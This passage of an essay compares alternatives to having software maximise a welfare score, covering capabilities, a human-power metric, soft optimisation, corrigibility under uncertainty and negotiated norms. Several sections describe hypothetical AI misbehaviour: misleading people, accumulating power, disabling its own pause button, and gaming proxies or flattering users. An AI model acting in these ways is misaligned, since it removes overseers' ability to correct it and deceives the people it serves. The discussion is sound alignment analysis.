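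Kandasamy therefore adds a separate rule that a minimum share of the benefits of automation must go back to people, however high the score. The right minimum is hard to determine. The paper's formula gives about 24% for the United States with the values it lists for comparing countries, but the paper reports about 42% from its simulations.

Most of the inputs come from public statistics, so officials can't raise the score by persuading residents to give positive answers. But nobody asks residents for their views. Kandasamy assumes that more time with family makes people better off, which isn't true of every family. "Agency" here also doesn't include the ability to vote the government out.

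### What people are able to do

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum would judge a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Sen compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. They may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more.

This approach deals well with adaptive preferences. The widows of Singur lacked good food and medical care whether or not they complained. In the polluted city, the publicity campaign would not improve residents' ability to breathe clean air, so a program that maximised capabilities would have no reason to run it.

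Capabilities are harder to measure than satisfaction, because a survey can record what people did more easily than what they could have done. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen helped inspire, uses length of life, schooling and income as proxies for capability. Officials can game these proxies, for instance by keeping children enrolled in schools that teach them little.

A government also has to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, practical reason and play, and wants governments to bring everyone up to a threshold in each, so more play can't make up for poor health. Sen prefers to leave the list to public debate. That gives citizens more authority, but the software would have no list to follow until they agreed on one.

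### Power measured in bits

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to do without such a list. People's preferences change and nobody can infer them reliably, so their AI system makes no guess about what anyone wants. It tries to increase the range of goals that people could achieve if they wanted to. In outline, it works like this:

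1. For each person and each possible goal, estimate V, the probability that the person would achieve the goal if they tried. This allows for their mistakes, what they know and how other people behave.
2. Square these probabilities and add them up over all the goals, X = Σ V². The person's power is log₂ X, measured in bits.
3. Add up 1/X over everyone, and try to keep this sum low both now and in the future.

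A resident who can get any of four jobs she chooses has X = 4, or 2 bits of power. If each application has only a 50% chance of success, X is 4 × (½)² = 1, and she has 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore gives the system a reason to make people's options reliable.

The third step protects people who have few options. Suppose Anna and Ben each have two options, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If Anna loses one, her term alone rises to 1, and giving Ben more options can never bring the total back down to 1. Heitzig and Potham connect this with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

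But the protection fails when enough other people gain. Suppose the other 499,999 residents of the city have 500 options each. Giving each of them one more would lower the sum by about 2, while taking away Anna's last choice would raise it by only 0.5, so the system would take away her choice. This is the same problem as ruining one resident to please everyone else very slightly.

Heitzig and Potham also work out how such a system would behave. It would avoid overwhelming people with options and ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. But it might mislead people about how others will behave if that helped them coordinate. It might make discoveries that only it could use, and so gain more power than the people it served. If it calculated that it was very helpful, it might disable its own pause button, which would leave the council with no authority over it.

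They tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated one person from the square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way without being told where she wanted to go. The experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test how the system would divide power between people.

Power is also a proxy, and Heitzig and Potham accept that their measure may miss important aspects of it. Counting reachable goals could give a choice between 500 kinds of toothpaste far more weight than the right to vote. Every open square in the grid counted as a goal, but for a city somebody would again have to draw up a list of which goals to count. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals, which would leave much of the choice to whoever trained the models.

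### Optimising less

Any objective may leave something out, so Heitzig and Potham make their system maximise only "softly", meaning that it favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one. There are several other ways to restrain an optimiser.

The simplest option is a limit that the program may not trade away. Suppose the city requires the repairs department to spend at least 6 of its 10 budget units on repairs. The program will spend exactly 6, because presentation still earns more points per unit. Tenants get 6 units of welfare instead of none, so the limit is well worth having, but it protects only what someone thought to include. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, add that listing possible harms becomes harder as AI systems act more independently and in more settings.

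Another approach is to aim for a result that is good enough. Heitzig (2024), in *My lab’s small AI safety agenda*, argues that welfare theorists have disagreed for centuries, so nobody can specify welfare precisely enough for a powerful optimiser. He concludes that no powerful AI system should optimise any objective. Instead, people would set an acceptable range for the expected score, and the system would look for a policy whose expected score falls within it. They would also set the desired chance of success well below 100%, because maximising that chance would also be optimising.

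This doesn't determine which acceptable policy the system picks. If the repairs department needs a score of 10, it can spend its whole budget on repairs, or it can spend 6⅔ units on presentation, which earns 1.5 points per unit, and save the rest. A department that meets the target as cheaply as possible will choose presentation, without repairing anything for tenants.

A quantiliser chooses at random from the better options, which can give a better result than choosing the highest scorer. In the earlier search of 100,000 policies, a software fault had inflated the score of the top policy, whose true benefit was only about 1.5. A quantiliser picking from the top 1% would choose a faulty policy only about once in a hundred times, and its average benefit would be about 2.6. Quantilising would help much less if half of the top 1% were faulty.

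A reader of Heitzig's post objected that a highly capable system with the wrong goals is dangerous whether or not it maximises anything. Heitzig accepts that giving up optimisation is not enough to make AI safe, but thinks it is necessary. His later proposal with Potham is less strict, since it softly maximises an objective.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a different restraint in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wants machines to pursue what people want while remaining uncertain what that is, and to learn about it from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people correct it.

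Suppose the city's software is considering a merger of two schools. It estimates a 60% chance that the merger would benefit residents by 10 units and a 40% chance that it would harm them by 5 units. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 units on average. If the council knows whether the merger would help and can stop a bad one, asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units, so the software should ask the council and accept its answer.

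But if the council judges correctly only 70% of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 5 = 3.6, which is less than going ahead without asking. The software would also stop asking once it rated the merger as certain to be good. A council that wants the final say would be safer with a fixed rule that the software must obey the council.

Russell's approach partly answers the objection about proxies, because the machine treats a satisfaction score as evidence of what people want rather than as the goal. It leaves open what to do when residents want different things, or when the machine can influence the behaviour it learns from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that advocates of preference-based AI, including Russell, recognise these problems.

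### Advice instead of orders

Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, would not have government optimise at all. They support measuring happiness but object to making it a target. One of their reasons is that governments and citizens would then manipulate the figures.

In their model, a government cares about the public's happiness, its own ideology and the private benefits of office. It pursues this mixture of goals when its re-election looks safe, and otherwise pursues votes. It maximises happiness only in special circumstances, such as when whatever wins votes also makes people happy.

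Even a selfless government would face questions that a happiness total can't settle. Suppose two people suffer the same injury in a car accident, and one soon recovers her old level of happiness. A program that maximised happiness would tend to have a court award her less compensation. It would also tend to make others pay the income tax of people who care a great deal about money, because those people suffer more from paying it. Frey and Stutzer think citizens should decide such questions through a political process.

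Frey and Stutzer would use happiness research to compare institutions and inform public debate. Researchers could study how a region's constitutional rules on taxing and spending affect people's wellbeing, instead of searching for the tax rates that make people happiest. They could also examine rules on working hours or compulsory retirement. Frey and Stutzer want several indicators, published for regions and towns as well as countries, so that voters can compare their own government with others.

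Under this plan, the imaginary city could keep most of its software. The program would forecast how a new clinic might affect health, loneliness and life satisfaction, and the council would publish the forecasts and vote. The council could weigh these effects differently in each case, and could decide to take in refugees even if crowding made residents slightly less content.

Voters would gain authority, but they might ignore good evidence or outvote a miserable minority. Publishing a league table of towns would also give mayors a reason to manipulate the figures, though a weaker one than if budgets depended on them.

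### Norms for a particular job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against pooling everyone's preferences into one total. They suggest instead that each AI system should meet standards suited to its job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should admit when it is unsure what someone values, help them with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and refuse to harm others on their behalf. The people affected would negotiate these standards.

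Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept numerical scores for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh one value against another, such as planning a trip. The city could likewise use a score to design its bus timetable. Applicants, neighbours and officials might agree that the program that handles council housing must treat similar cases alike, give its reasons in writing and allow appeals to a person. It could follow these rules without measuring anyone's satisfaction.

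Not every decision has to go to the majority, either. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduced copyrighted stories, for example, but the norm could give copyright holders a veto.

In a negotiation, people with little power may get poor terms, and future residents can't take part. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to decide what the norms should be. Officials and programs can also follow a rule, such as one requiring a reply, without serving its purpose. One Chinese petition office replied to a complaint about toxic gas with a letter about a housing project.

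*Positive Alignment* proposes a more ambitious aim, that AI systems should support human and ecological flourishing as well as avoid harm. Flourishing here includes health, meaning, character and close relationships. The paper, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares AI safety with twentieth-century psychology, which learned a great deal about mental illness but much less about living well.

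Laukkonen and colleagues warn against treating wellbeing as one quantity to maximise, because people should direct their own lives. Someone could choose an assistant that encourages her long-term goals, while her neighbour could choose one that just follows instructions. They call this "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets the goals.

That distinction suits a personal assistant better than a government. A resident can choose her own chatbot, but she shares the city's air and tax system with everyone else. Laukkonen and colleagues propose many centres of oversight, so that communities can adapt AI systems to their own values. A neighbourhood could then decide how its school used AI, but neighbourhoods along the same river would still need to decide together about pollution.

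The programme is a research agenda that has not yet been tested. Tests of whether AI improves people's lives are only beginning to appear, and a company that trained a model to do well on them would be optimising another proxy. A chatbot might score highly by making users feel that they were flourishing, whether or not they were.

### Welfare returns as a test

Supporters of welfare-based policy can also reply that people will judge any procedure a government adopts by what it does to their lives. Suppose the city negotiates careful norms for all its software, and ten years later its residents are sicker and lonelier than those of a similar city nearby. The city's residents would have a good reason to change the norms. Frey and Stutzer themselves want to know how institutions affect people's wellbeing, and Heitzig and Potham value power partly because they consider it essential to wellbeing.

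A utilitarian can separate the standard for judging a decision from the method of making it. She can hold that the best policy is the one that produces the most welfare, and still advise a city not to let a program search for that policy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw the same distinction when they warn AI developers not to confuse the rule for combining people's ratings with society's ultimate aims.

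This reply is strong because a procedure that reliably made people's lives go badly would be hard to defend. But it doesn't show that welfare is the only test. Residents might reasonably keep an elected council even if a general could make them slightly more content. The reply also gives up much of the original proposal. A council that reviews people's welfare every few years optimises for the measure far less intensively than a program that searches thousands of policies every night.

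| Alternative | Can anyone measure it? | How does it combine people? | Can a program game it or change people to meet it? | Who has authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Utility Factor | Mostly, from public statistics | Averages and an inequality index | Yes, extra leisure can hide low pay | Whoever sets the values and the minimum |
| Capabilities | Achievements are easier to measure than options | A list, with thresholds for each person | Lowering expectations fails, but faking achievements works | Whoever writes the list |
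| Human power | Only with a detailed model of society | A sum that favours people with few options | Yes, by misleading people about each other | Unclear if the system can disable its pause button |
| Fixed limits | Only for harms that someone foresaw | Can protect each person separately | It can go right up to the limit | Whoever can change the limits |
| Good enough | Needs a score | Needs a formula | Less often, if it picks among options well | Whoever sets the target |
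| Uncertain objective | Inferred from behaviour | Unresolved | Yes, if it influences that behaviour | People, while the system trusts their judgement |
| Happiness research as advice | Yes, with several indicators | Voters weigh the results | There is less to gain, but rankings still tempt officials | Voters and their representatives |
| Negotiated norms | Compliance is often easier to check than welfare | Bargaining, sometimes with vetoes | It can obey the letter of a rule | Whoever takes part in the negotiation |
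| Flourishing-oriented AI | Only early tests exist | People and communities choose their own aims | Yes, flattery can pass for support | Users and communities, if companies let them choose |
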